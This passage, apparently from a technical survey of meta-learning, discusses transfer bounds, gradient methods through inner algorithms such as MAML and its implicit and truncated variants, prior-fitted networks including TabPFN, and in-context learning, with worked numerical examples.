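where $k$ is the number of examples from the new task and the inputs are suitably scaled. By this formula an example from another task counts for $2^{-d}$ of an example from the new one. A thousand tasks with 20 examples each are worth about 20 new examples in ten dimensions, and about a fiftieth of one example in twenty.

The proof reduces estimation to guessing which task the examples came from. Suppose the environment contains 1,024 well-separated tasks, so identifying one takes ten bits of information. If the learner knows 100 of them perfectly and the new task is one of the other 924, identifying it still takes 9.85 bits, almost all of which must come from the new task's examples. If those examples carry at most three bits, knowing the 100 other tasks lowers the bound by only about 2.5%.

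These limits don't apply to the transfer risk, which averages over tasks. Konobeev and colleagues object that worst-case bounds can hide the benefit of meta-learning entirely. If the class of environments is rich enough, the worst one has unrelated tasks, where even the best meta-learner does no better than an ordinary learner. Lucas and colleagues defend the worst case for safety-critical uses such as medical diagnosis, where good average performance is not enough. They also suspect that their own bound is too weak when there are many tasks. Their analysis of a Bayesian estimator suggests that its error falls more slowly in some respects than the lower bound allows, and that a sharper proof may be possible.

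### The size of the bounds for neural networks

For neural networks, published constants can make a bound useless at few-shot sizes. Guan, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Margin-Based Transfer Bounds for Meta Learning with Deep Feature Embedding*, study classifiers that keep a learned representation fixed on new tasks. Their loss is 0 if the correct class outscores every other by at least a margin $\rho$, and rises to 1 as that lead shrinks to zero. For $k$ classes, the main part of their penalty is

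$$\frac k\rho\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt T}\right)\big(C_1\sqrt v+C_2\big),$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the scoring functions. If scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, the constants are $C_1\approx347b$ and $C_2\ge117b$.

With five classes, five examples per class, a thousand tasks, and the most favourable plausible values, $v=1$ and $\rho=2b$, the penalty is about 270, for a loss that can't exceed 1. If $n$ and $T$ were equal, each would have to exceed five million for the penalty to fall below 1, and a deep network has a much larger $v$. The theorem shows how the guarantee scales with the number of classes, tasks and examples, but it can't give a useful guarantee for any actual few-shot classifier.

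This complexity penalty is also the same for every representation, so minimising the bound over representations means minimising the average margin loss on the training examples. Guan and colleagues train existing few-shot methods with a related loss that is easier to optimise, and get competitive accuracy on three benchmarks. This result supports the margin loss as a training objective, but it is weak evidence for the bound.

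PAC-Bayes penalties vary with the learned prior and can be much smaller, but for large networks they are small only if the prior is very good. Consider a network with a million weights whose priors and posteriors are normal with equal variances. If adapting to a task moves each weight by a tenth of its prior standard deviation, the divergence is 5,000, and the within-task penalty with 20 examples is about 11. To reduce the penalty to 0.5, the average movement would have to be under 0.005 standard deviations. A wider prior reduces the movement in standard deviations, but the posteriors widen with it, which makes the network's predictions more random and may raise its training error.

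A vacuous bound can still be a good objective. Subtracting a constant from the bound doesn't move its minimum, so the choice of meta-parameter depends on how the penalty varies between candidates. But if the penalty overstates the harm from moving away from the prior, the meta-parameter that minimizes the bound will make tasks share too much. Checking for this requires an independent set of tasks.

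### The bound and the objective in recent work

Two papers from 2026 show how much the theorem and the training objective can differ. One of them, *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, June 2026), addresses the data scaling law, the empirical finding that models pretrained on more data learn new tasks from fewer examples. In Maurer's theorem, more tasks shrink an added term. Fukuchi and colleagues wanted a guarantee that more pretraining data makes the error fall faster as the new task's dataset grows.

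Their meta-parameter is a representation, on top of which each task fits a function of adjustable complexity $J$. A simple function may fit poorly, while a complex one needs more examples. If the best fit with complexity $J$ has an error of order $J^{-2\alpha}$, then the total error with $n$ examples is of order

$$J^{-2\alpha}+\frac{J\ln n}{n},$$

and the best $J$ makes it fall like $(n/\ln n)^{-\beta}$ with $\beta=2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$. A better representation has a larger $\alpha$. With a thousand examples, and ignoring constants, raising $\alpha$ from $\frac12$ to 1 lowers the error from 0.083 to 0.036.

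For each observed task and each candidate representation, the method estimates the smallest complexity that is enough. It accepts a value of $J$ if fitting any more complex function would change the predictions by no more than sampling noise could explain. It then picks the representation for which the largest of these complexities, over all observed tasks, is smallest. With $m$ examples from each observed task, and enough tasks, the error on a new task falls like

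$$\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-\beta^*+O(1/\ln^{\gamma}m)},$$

where $\beta^*$ is the best exponent that any single representation can guarantee for all tasks and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The exponent improves with $m$, as the scaling law requires, but slowly. Even with $\gamma=1$, halving the allowance for a shortfall means squaring $m$, for instance from a thousand examples per task to a million.

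The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no number for any real system. It also assumes that the set of candidate representations meets two restrictions, and Fukuchi and colleagues say that finding a concrete set that meets both is an open problem. Their experiments used a different objective, which added a penalty on the size of the network's weight matrices to MAML, prototypical networks and two other methods. They trained the networks on miniImageNet and then fit them to varying amounts of data from another image collection. The penalty lowered the test error, which suggests that simpler networks transfer better, but the experiments didn't test the algorithm in the theorem.

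Huang and Michailidis (September 2026) also minimise an objective that differs from their PAC-Bayes bound, and they state that the bound only motivates it. Each of their tasks is a system whose state $x$ changes according to $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$ plus noise, and the learner must estimate the matrix $A$ from a short record. They learn a normal prior over such matrices, from which the posterior for a new system follows exactly. Their objective adds the average loss on each training record, the divergence from posterior to prior, and some extra penalties.

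Their theorem takes the learned prior as given. It has no counterpart to the terms with $c$ above, so it doesn't bound the transfer risk of a prior learned from $T$ systems. They study that question by experiment instead, and find that increasing the number of training systems from five to a hundred cut the error in $A$ by about 90%. The bound for a new system also includes the measured error on that system's later, held-out states, so one can't calculate it when the prediction is needed.

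The bound is also numerically loose. For stable systems with 50 dimensions, the bound on the total squared error of a five-step forecast averaged 17.7, while the actual error was 0.026. For strongly unstable systems of the same size, the figures were 529 and 0.037. The theory bounds the error of a single step, and extending that bound to a forecast multiplies it by a factor that grows rapidly when the system amplifies small errors. The bound does rise with instability, so it is some indication of where forecasts are risky.

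Because the posterior is exact and the loss is a negative log-probability, the objective's loss and divergence terms add up to the negative log marginal likelihood, divided by the length of the record. Apart from the extra penalties, this is empirical Bayes. For stable 50-dimensional systems, however, Huang and Michailidis report an error in $A$ of 1.22 for a separate empirical Bayes version, compared with 0.21 for their own objective. All the records in that experiment had the same length, so the two objectives should agree up to a constant factor, and the difference must come from the extra penalties or from details of the optimisation. Removing any one penalty changed the error by less than 0.01.

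One of those penalties discourages a prior whose average system amplifies its own state. It is not part of the PAC-Bayes theorem, but removing it raised the forecast error for strongly unstable 50-dimensional systems from 0.037 to 0.082, although the error in $A$ hardly changed.

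## Minimising a surrogate: gradients through the inner algorithm

A meta-sample is enough to calculate any of the surrogates described so far, but minimising one may still be hard. The bus company could try a few hundred pairs of $h$ and $w$ and keep the best. A network's starting point can have a million entries, which is too many to search this way, and testing each new value means running the inner algorithm on the tasks again. Most methods therefore follow the surrogate's gradient. This gradient has to pass through the inner algorithm, because the meta-parameter affects the surrogate only by changing what that algorithm learns.

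### The two-level problem

Let $\theta$ be the meta-parameter, $\varphi_t(\theta)$ the parameters that the inner algorithm learns from the training part of task $t$, and $L_t$ the error on the held-out part. The train-validation objective then leads to the problem

$$\min_\theta F(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t\big(\varphi_t(\theta)\big),\qquad \varphi_t(\theta)=A_\theta\big(Z_t^{(r)}\big).$$

The outer problem is to choose $\theta$. The inner problem is whatever $A_\theta$ has to solve on each task, and since this is usually a minimisation too, researchers call the whole thing bilevel optimisation. By the chain rule,

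$$\nabla F(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_t^\top\,\nabla L_t(\varphi_t),\qquad J_t=\frac{d\varphi_t}{d\theta}.$$

The factor $\nabla L_t(\varphi_t)$ is an ordinary gradient, evaluated at the learned parameters. The Jacobian $J_t$ measures how the learned parameters change with the meta-parameter, and it is the harder factor to compute. With a million weights and a million meta-parameters, it has $10^{12}$ entries. But the formula needs only its product with one vector, which one can compute or approximate without forming the whole matrix.

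### Differentiating through every step

In MAML, $\theta$ is the starting point and the inner algorithm takes gradient steps on the training error $\hat L_t$. After one step, $\varphi_t=\theta-\alpha\nabla\hat L_t(\theta)$, so

$$J_t=I-\alpha H_t(\theta),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\hat L_t$. After several steps, $J_t$ is a product of such factors, one for each point along the inner path. Multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient. Finn and colleagues do it with one extra backward pass through the network.

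Memory is often the tighter limit. Backpropagation works from the last inner step back to the first, so it needs the intermediate results of every step. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, MAML's memory use on 20-way five-shot Omniglot tasks grew in proportion to the number of inner steps and filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps, with a network of only four layers.

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, compare several ways to reduce this cost. Their formulas give the following rough figures for a network with a million weights and an inner run of 10,000 steps, counting four bytes per number and only the stored weights and derivatives:

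| Method | Memory | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, storing every step | 40 GB | Exact |
| Backpropagation, storing every hundredth step and recomputing the rest | Under 1 GB | Exact, in about twice the time |
| Forward differentiation, one meta-parameter | 4 MB | Exact |
| Forward differentiation, a million meta-parameters | 4 TB | Exact |
| Backpropagation through the last 100 steps only | 0.4 GB | Approximate |

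Forward differentiation updates the derivative of the weights alongside the weights. It doesn't need to store earlier weights, but it keeps a separate derivative for each meta-parameter. It therefore works well for learning a step size but is impractical for a starting point, which has many meta-parameters.

### Two tasks and three starting points

A small example without sampling error shows what the Jacobian does. Two tasks are equally likely, and each has a loss of the form $\frac a2(\theta-c)^2$, with $a=1$ and $c=0$ for the first and $a=9$ and $c=1$ for the second. Adaptation is one gradient step of size $\alpha=0.1$, which multiplies the distance from $\theta$ to $c$ by $1-\alpha a$, or 0.9 for the first task and 0.1 for the second.

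The second task is easy, in the sense that one step takes the learner most of the way from any start. The first is hard because one step barely helps, so a good start should be near its solution. After adaptation the average loss is

$$F(\theta)=\frac12\left(0.405\,\theta^2+0.045\,(\theta-1)^2\right),$$

which is lowest at $\theta=0.1$.

First-order MAML is a cheaper version that replaces $J_t$ with the identity matrix. It still evaluates the gradient at the adapted parameters, but omits the factor $1-\alpha a$ from the chain rule. A third option skips adaptation during meta-learning and minimises the average loss of $\theta$ itself. All three settle at a weighted average of the two solutions, with different weights:

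| Method | Weight on a task | Start | Average loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | $a(1-\alpha a)^2$ | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| First-order MAML | $a(1-\alpha a)$ | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Loss before adaptation | $a$ | 0.9 | 0.164 |

The first-order method gives the two tasks equal weight here. From any start between 0.1 and 0.5, it moves upwards, away from the best start, and more data would not correct this.

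The weights for MAML and for the loss before adaptation agree with the formulas that Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) give for linear regression with one inner step in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* They find that MAML has a large advantage over training without adaptation only if some tasks are much harder than others, the hard tasks' solutions lie close together, and the easy tasks' solutions are far from those. If the hard tasks' solutions are scattered, no single starting point can be near them all.

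Their formulas also cover the error from small datasets. Suppose the two losses come from noiseless linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and the inner step uses only ten examples. The best start then moves from 0.1 to about 0.66. Ten examples give a poor estimate of the second task's curvature, so the step sometimes overshoots or falls well short. Starting closer to that task's solution reduces the resulting error. With 100 examples, the best start is about 0.23.

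### Dropping the second derivatives

First-order MAML looks bad in this example, but it was about as accurate as full MAML in the experiments of Finn and colleagues. On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, its accuracy was 48.07% with one image per class and 63.15% with five, compared with 48.70% and 63.11% for full MAML. Leaving out the second derivatives made the network computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that common networks are nearly linear over short distances. If so, the Hessian is close to zero, and leaving it out changes the gradient very little.

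The first-order approximation looks less reliable on harder tasks. For 20-way one-shot Omniglot, *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* lists accuracies of 89.4% for first-order MAML and 95.8% for MAML. The figures come from different papers, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap.

The error depends on the size of the inner step. With $\alpha=0.01$ in the two-task example, MAML and first-order MAML would start at almost the same point, 0.884 and 0.892. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) proves guarantees with the same pattern for general losses. Full MAML can make the gradient of its objective arbitrarily small. First-order MAML is guaranteed to reduce it only to a level proportional to $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ. The approximation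 therefore adds little error when the steps are small or the tasks are alike.

*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) finds the same kind of limit for agents that learn by trial and error. Its bound on the bias of the first-order gradient is

$$\alpha LG\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $L$ limits the curvature, $G$ limits the gradient and $m$ is the number of samples in the inner step. The bound stays at $\alpha LG$ even with unlimited samples. An upper bound can't prove that the bias is real, but the two-task example has no sampling error and the bias there is plain.

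Fallah and colleagues also propose a way to keep the missing term without second derivatives. One computes the gradient of the training error at two points slightly to either side of $\theta$ and takes the difference:

$$H_t(\theta)\,v\approx\frac{\nabla\hat L_t(\theta+\delta v)-\nabla\hat L_t(\theta-\delta v)}{2\delta}.$$

The version of MAML built on this has the same guarantee as the full method. For neural networks, it saves less computation than the paper's general comparison suggests, because backpropagation already multiplies a Hessian by a vector efficiently, as the paper notes.

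### Differentiating at the inner optimum

Implicit MAML gets rid of the inner path altogether. With its penalty on the distance from $\theta$, the inner algorithm returns

$$\varphi_t=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\{\hat L_t(\varphi)+\frac\lambda2\|\varphi-\theta\|^2\right\}.$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\hat L_t(\varphi_t)+\lambda(\varphi_t-\theta)=0$. This equation has to stay true when $\theta$ changes. Differentiating it gives $(H_t+\lambda I)J_t=\lambda I$, and therefore

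$$J_t=\left(I+\frac1\lambda H_t(\varphi_t)\right)^{-1}.$$

The Jacobian depends only on where the inner run ended, so the inner algorithm can take any number of steps, or use components that have no derivative, without using more memory. A matrix with $10^{12}$ entries is still too large to invert, but the conjugate gradient method finds the required product from a few Hessian-vector products. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* reports a synthetic regression test in which two conjugate gradient iterations left a small error in the gradient and five removed it.

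This gradient is exact, but for a different inner algorithm from MAML's, so it may lead to a different start. With $\lambda=1$, the penalised minimum lies half of the way from the start to $c$ on the first example task and nine-tenths of the way on the second, and the best start is about 0.26. On 20-way one-shot Omniglot, implicit MAML reached 94.5% accuracy with gradient descent as the inner optimiser and 96.2% with a second-order optimiser, compared with 95.8% for MAML. On miniImageNet, the differences were well within the margins of error.

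The formula assumes that the inner algorithm has reached the minimum, which it rarely does. Shaban and colleagues objected in 2018 that using it at an approximate solution gives no control over the error and may not even produce a direction that lowers the objective. The theorem behind implicit MAML partly resolves this objection. If the losses are smooth and the penalty is strong enough to make the inner problem strongly convex (curved upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount), then solving the inner problem accurately enough makes the error in the gradient as small as required. With a neural network and a weak penalty, the inner problem may not be strongly convex.

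Implicit differentiation also can't tune anything that affects only how the inner algorithm reaches the minimum, such as the step size. It can't learn a starting point either if the inner problem has a single minimum and no penalty that depends on the starting point, since every start then leads to the same minimum.

The gradient of the regularised training error that Denevi and colleagues minimised in 2019 doesn't require the Jacobian of the fitted weights. This error is the minimum value of the inner problem, so a small change in the fitted weights doesn't change it to first order. The gradient of a held-out error generally does require the Jacobian, because the fitted weights don't minimise that error.

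### Long inner runs

Few-shot learning usually takes a few inner steps, but training a network from scratch takes thousands. Learning a step size schedule or a whole optimiser for training from scratch therefore requires differentiating through all of those steps or truncating the calculation.

Shaban and colleagues run the inner algorithm to the end but backpropagate through only the last $K$ steps. If each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, a change made 50 steps before the end keeps only about 0.5% of its influence, so ignoring it barely affects the gradient. They prove that the bias falls exponentially with $K$ when the inner problem is strongly convex. In their experiments, truncation often did as well as full backpropagation in half the time. But in a direction where each step multiplies the error by 0.999, 95% of the influence remains after 50 steps, and truncation would miss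 nearly all of it. They also construct a problem in which the outer objective depends directly on the meta-parameter and truncation never leads to a point where the true gradient is zero.

This kind of truncation is useless for learning a starting point. The starting point enters the calculation only at the first step, so its gradient is zero if the backward pass stops before reaching that step.

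Leaving out early steps can sometimes improve the gradient. Suppose the inner run is meant to approximate an exact minimum, and we estimate the derivative at that minimum by the derivative of the latest iterate. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) explains why this estimate can get worse before it gets better, even while the iterates steadily approach the solution. Each step's derivative uses the slopes and curvatures at the current iterate, which early in the run differ from those at the solution, and the resulting errors accumulate before they fade. If every step reduces the distance to the solution by a factor $\rho$, the paper's bound on the derivative's error after $k$ steps contains a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$. With $\rho=0.9$, this factor rises from 1 at the first step to 3.9 around the tenth, and falls below 1 again only at the 35th.

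Mehmood and colleagues show that excluding the early steps from the derivative reduces the problem and saves memory. Starting each inner run from the previous solution has a similar effect, because the early iterates are already close. This warm start works when the inner problem changes little between outer steps, as in tuning a regulariser on one dataset, and less well when every step brings a new task. MAML with five inner steps doesn't have this problem, because a new task will also get five steps and the objective therefore requires the derivative of the fifth iterate.

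Another way to save computation is to shorten the inner run, for example by scoring the network after 100 steps when the real run will take 20,000. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows that this changes the objective to one that strongly favours small step sizes. A network's loss is typically steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Noise in the gradients makes the weights jump about in the steep directions, and lowering the step size immediately reduces these jumps and improves the score. Progress along the flat directions takes many large steps, so it adds almost nothing to the score of a short run.

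Wu and colleagues tested how tuning over a short horizon affects training, using a noisy quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions. They tuned the step size and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and measured the expected loss after 250 steps. The loss was 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the final loss, 42.19 with the best fixed setting, and 63.86 with a schedule that minimised the next step's loss at every step. Without noise, the one-step schedule did as well as the optimised one. They also tuned schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, training loss was over a thousand times higher with the schedule tuned on 100-step runs than with the one tuned on full-length runs, though the gap in classification error was smaller.

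Few-shot learning escapes this bias, as Wu and colleagues point out, because there the short run is the real one.

Long runs have a different problem, which Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* for optimisers that are themselves small neural networks. The derivative through a run of gradient descent contains a product with one factor of the form $1-\alpha a$ for each step. If every factor is $-1.1$, the product over 100 steps is about 13,800. On a realistic loss, the final result can also jump when the meta-parameter barely changes. They trained a small network for 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, holding everything random fixed, and the trained networks differed drastically. Even an exact gradient of such a function may not predict the function's behaviour a short distance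 away.

Splitting the run into short segments and differentiating each separately avoids the explosion but brings back a bias, because each segment treats its starting weights as fixed. Metz and colleagues tried this on the learning rate of a standard optimiser, starting near the best value. With very short segments, meta-learning moved the learning rate away from that value and worsened the results. The sum of the segments' gradients was negatively correlated with the true gradient.

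### Search without gradients

The remedy of Metz and colleagues was to smooth the objective by averaging it over small random changes to the meta-parameter. One can estimate the gradient of this average without differentiating anything. Evolution strategies add random noise $\epsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to $\theta$, run the inner algorithm with $\theta+\epsilon$ and with $\theta-\epsilon$, and average

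$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big(F(\theta+\epsilon)-F(\theta-\epsilon)\big)$$

over many draws. In the two-task example, the scores at 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.0765 and 0.0405. Their difference divided by 0.2 is 0.18, which is the exact slope at 0.5, the point where first-order MAML measures a slope of zero and stops. With a million meta-parameters, each pair of runs measures the slope in only one random direction, so the estimate is very noisy.

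Metz and colleagues therefore combined this estimate with one from backpropagation, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance at the time. The two variances could differ by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. Their learned optimiser, with about a thousand parameters, trained small image networks for 10,000 steps, faster than carefully tuned standard optimisers did.

Evolution strategies on short segments still have the truncation bias. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) remove it in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*. Each of several copies of the inner run receives new noise in every segment. The ordinary method multiplies the loss in the fifth segment by that segment's noise, even though the noise from the first four has also affected the weights. The persistent method multiplies it by the sum of the noise from all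 five segments. Its estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient is unbiased, and it can update the meta-parameter $\theta$ after every segment rather than only at the end of the run. These updates introduce a smaller error because the current weights partly depend on older values of $\theta$, but keeping the updates small limits this error.

Methods that need only scores can minimise the classification error directly. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods need a smooth substitute. Choices such as the number of layers or the type of inner algorithm don't vary continuously, so adding a little noise to them makes no sense. For these, one can try every option or a random selection, or use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Vicol and colleagues list several methods that also stop unpromising trials early.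 All these methods become impractical as the number of meta-parameters grows, which is why methods that learn whole starting points or representations rely on gradients.

### Ridge regression around a common mean

In one case the transfer risk is as easy to minimise as the error of ordinary linear regression. Denevi and colleagues showed this in 2018 for ridge regression around a common mean $h$, which is biased regularisation with squared loss. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs of a dataset, the inner algorithm has the exact solution

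$$w_h=C^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top Y}{n}+\lambda h\right),\qquad C=\frac{X^\top X}{n}+\lambda I.$$

The dataset determines $C$ and the first term in the brackets, and $h$ only adds a fixed multiple of itself. The error on a fresh example $(x,y)$ is therefore $\tilde y-\langle\tilde x,h\rangle$, with

$$\tilde x=\lambda C^{-1}x,\qquad \tilde y=y-\left\langle x,\,C^{-1}\frac{X^\top Y}{n}\right\rangle.$$

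With their factor of one-half in the loss, the transfer risk is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(h)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(\langle\tilde x,h\rangle-\tilde y\big)^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem in $h$, where each task, together with a test example, gives one data point $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$. Denevi and colleagues split each dataset, form the data points from the held-out part, and take one stochastic gradient step per task.

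The bus route has recorded delays of 7, 3, 6 and 8 minutes, and the algorithm trains on the first two with $w=\frac12$. It then predicts $\frac12h+2.5$. For the two held-out journeys, $\tilde x$ is $\frac12$ both times, and $\tilde y$ is 3.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second. At $h=5$ the average gradient is $-1$, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves $h$ to 5.1.

For environments where the best $h$ is the same at every dataset size, their bound shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with $n$ fixed. On the School dataset, which has 139 regression tasks, the method soon outperformed ridge regression run separately on each task as the number of training tasks grew.

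The transfer risk here is convex, so any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. Denevi and colleagues call this "an unusual property" in meta-learning. It holds because squared error is convex in the prediction, and the prediction is a linear function of $h$ plus a constant. Most inner algorithms make the prediction nonlinear, and convexity can then be lost even if the task loss is convex. For example, take a single task with the convex loss $\frac14\theta^4$ and one gradient step of size 1. The step takes $\theta$ to $\theta-\theta^3$, which is zero only when $\theta$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. The loss after adaptation therefore has three separate minima with higher values between them. In a less symmetrical example, gradient descent could stop at a poor minimum.

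Convexity can also depend on the choice of surrogate. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* proves that for ridge regression with a learned matrix $D$, the average training error (the train-train objective) is a convex function of $D$. The proof doesn't carry over to the held-out error. If $D$ is a single number and the only training example is $x=1,\ y=1$, the algorithm predicts $D/(D+1)$ at $x=1$. Its training error is $1/(D+1)^2$, which is convex. If a held-out example at the same input has the label 0, its error is $D^2/(D+1)^2$, which isn't convex because it rises and then levels off towards 1.

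## Choosing the task distribution: simulated tasks and environment shift

The methods described so far can use only recorded tasks. A designer can instead write the environment as a program that generates tasks. The bus company's program might draw a route's average delay from a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, then draw any number of journeys around that average with variance 4. The designer can then generate more routes, or the extra journey needed to test an algorithm that trains on four, with almost no effort.

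Anyone can measure the transfer risk under such a program as precisely as computing time allows. For the algorithm with $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$, the loss on a fifth journey has mean 4.5 and variance 40.5, so a standard error of 0.01 takes 405,000 simulated routes. The program also records each route's true average, which no real dataset contains. Scoring predictions against that average instead of the fifth journey removes the journey's noise. The mean loss falls to 0.5, and 5,000 routes give the same standard error.

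But real tasks may not resemble the simulated ones. For example, coin environments A and B produce identical two-flip datasets, so a designer who simulates A when the real coins follow B could not discover the mistake from two-flip datasets, no matter how many they collected.

### Prior-fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-fitted networks, in which a neural network serves as the entire inner algorithm. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes a labelled dataset $D$ and a new input $x$, and outputs a probability for each possible answer $y$. Its weights $\theta$ are the meta-parameter, and they stay fixed when a new task arrives. Training repeats four steps:

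1. Draw a task from the program and a dataset from the task.
2. Hold out some of the examples and give the network the rest with their labels.
3. Score the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each correct held-out label.
4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that improves the score.

This is the train-validation objective with new tasks at every step, so there is no fixed meta-sample to overfit. The number of labelled examples varies at random, which prepares one network for many dataset sizes. The gradient is also simple, because the inner algorithm is a single pass through the network with no optimisation.

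The ideal network makes the Bayesian prediction $p(y\mid x,D)$ with the program as the prior, as the best algorithm for any known environment does. If a network outputs the distribution $q$, its average score over the simulated tasks that produce the dataset $D$ is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\ln q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when $q=p$. So a flexible enough network that minimises the score exactly makes the Bayesian prediction for every dataset.

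In environment A, for example, a coin that has landed heads twice has probability $8/9$ of being one that always lands heads, and its next flip is heads with probability $11/12$. Among simulated coins that start with two heads, 11 in 12 land heads on the next flip, so an output of $11/12$ gets the best average score. Nobody has to apply Bayes' rule, so the same procedure works for programs where the calculation would be intractable.

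A trained network only approximates this ideal. Müller and colleagues tested the approximation on Gaussian processes, a type of distribution over functions that allows the exact Bayesian prediction to be calculated. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and training on more simulated datasets brought them closer. When the parameters of the Gaussian process were random, there was no exact formula for comparison, but the network scored better than two standard approximations. It also made predictions more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

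### TabPFN

The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained entirely on simulated tables. For each table, a program generates a random graph with arrows from causes to effects and sends random numbers through it. At each arrow, the program transforms the numbers with a small neural network, a decision tree or a conversion into categories, and adds noise. Some points in the graph provide the table's input columns, and another provides the column to be predicted. The program then distorts, rounds or deletes some values so that TabPFN also learns to handle messy tables.

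Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards and used about 130 million tables, each with up to 2,048 labelled rows and 128 held-out ones. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Their scoring gives the best method on each dataset 1 and the worst 0, so gaps in score can correspond to small differences in accuracy where all the methods do about equally well. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN's average score with default settings was 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Tuning for up to four hours raised the scores to 0.952 and 0.822. On the 28 regression datasets, the default scores were closer, at 0.923 and 0.872.

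Real data still influenced the program, because Hollmann and colleagues chose its settings by random search, training a network with each candidate and scoring it on real development datasets. This is meta-learning one level up, where the environment is tuned and the development datasets are the meta-sample. The winning settings' scores on those datasets are therefore too optimistic, but the 57 test datasets were separate.

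Some evidence suggests that the simulated tables don't match real ones exactly. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports better results after further training on real data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists an earlier version that also continues its training on real tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the network's probabilities also depend on the simulator. An ideal network's 90% intervals would contain 90% of the answers in simulated tables, but could contain more or fewer in real ones.

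TabPFN sharpens its probabilities by default, for example from 0.80 to about 0.82. A perfect Bayesian predictor would not need this correction on tasks from its own simulator. But TabPFN also averages several predictions for each row, which tends to make the probabilities less extreme, so the correction may be unrelated to the simulator.

The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The newest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters and handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. It leads TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, where it scores 84 Elo points more than Google's TabFM and takes a tenth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 62% of comparisons with TabFM.

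### In-context learning and the Bayes gap

In-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, has the same structure as a prior-fitted network. The prompt contains the dataset, the weights are the meta-parameter, and the inner algorithm is the computation the network performs on the prompt.

Wakayama and Suzuki bound how fast the Bayes gap, the part of the risk that training can reduce, shrinks with the number of training prompts $N$, each from a new task, and the number of examples per prompt $p$. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, the bound is of order

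$$(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)}+\frac1N,$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of input variables, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the data. With $\alpha=1$ and one input variable, halving the first term takes four times as much data. With ten variables it takes about 90 times as much. The second term depends only on the number of tasks, so longer prompts can't fully make up for a shortage of tasks.

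To test this, Wakayama and Suzuki trained an ordinary transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks, for which they could calculate the Bayes gap exactly. A formula of the same form as the bound explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3% and 2%, respectively.

Even the best predictor is left with posterior variance, some of which comes from not knowing which type of task the prompt contains. Under the paper's assumptions, that part shrinks exponentially toward zero as the prompt gets longer. If each example halves the odds of a wrong type, ten examples reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. In the experiment, the transformer came close to a predictor that knew the type in advance after a few examples, but it needed more when the labels were noisier.

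### Learning statistical estimators

A network can also learn to do classical statistics from simulated tasks. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, draw a parameter from a chosen distribution, simulate a dataset with it, and train a network to estimate the parameter from the data. Because the true parameter is known, they can score the estimate without a further example. With squared error, the Bayes gap is again the network's mean squared distance from the posterior mean.

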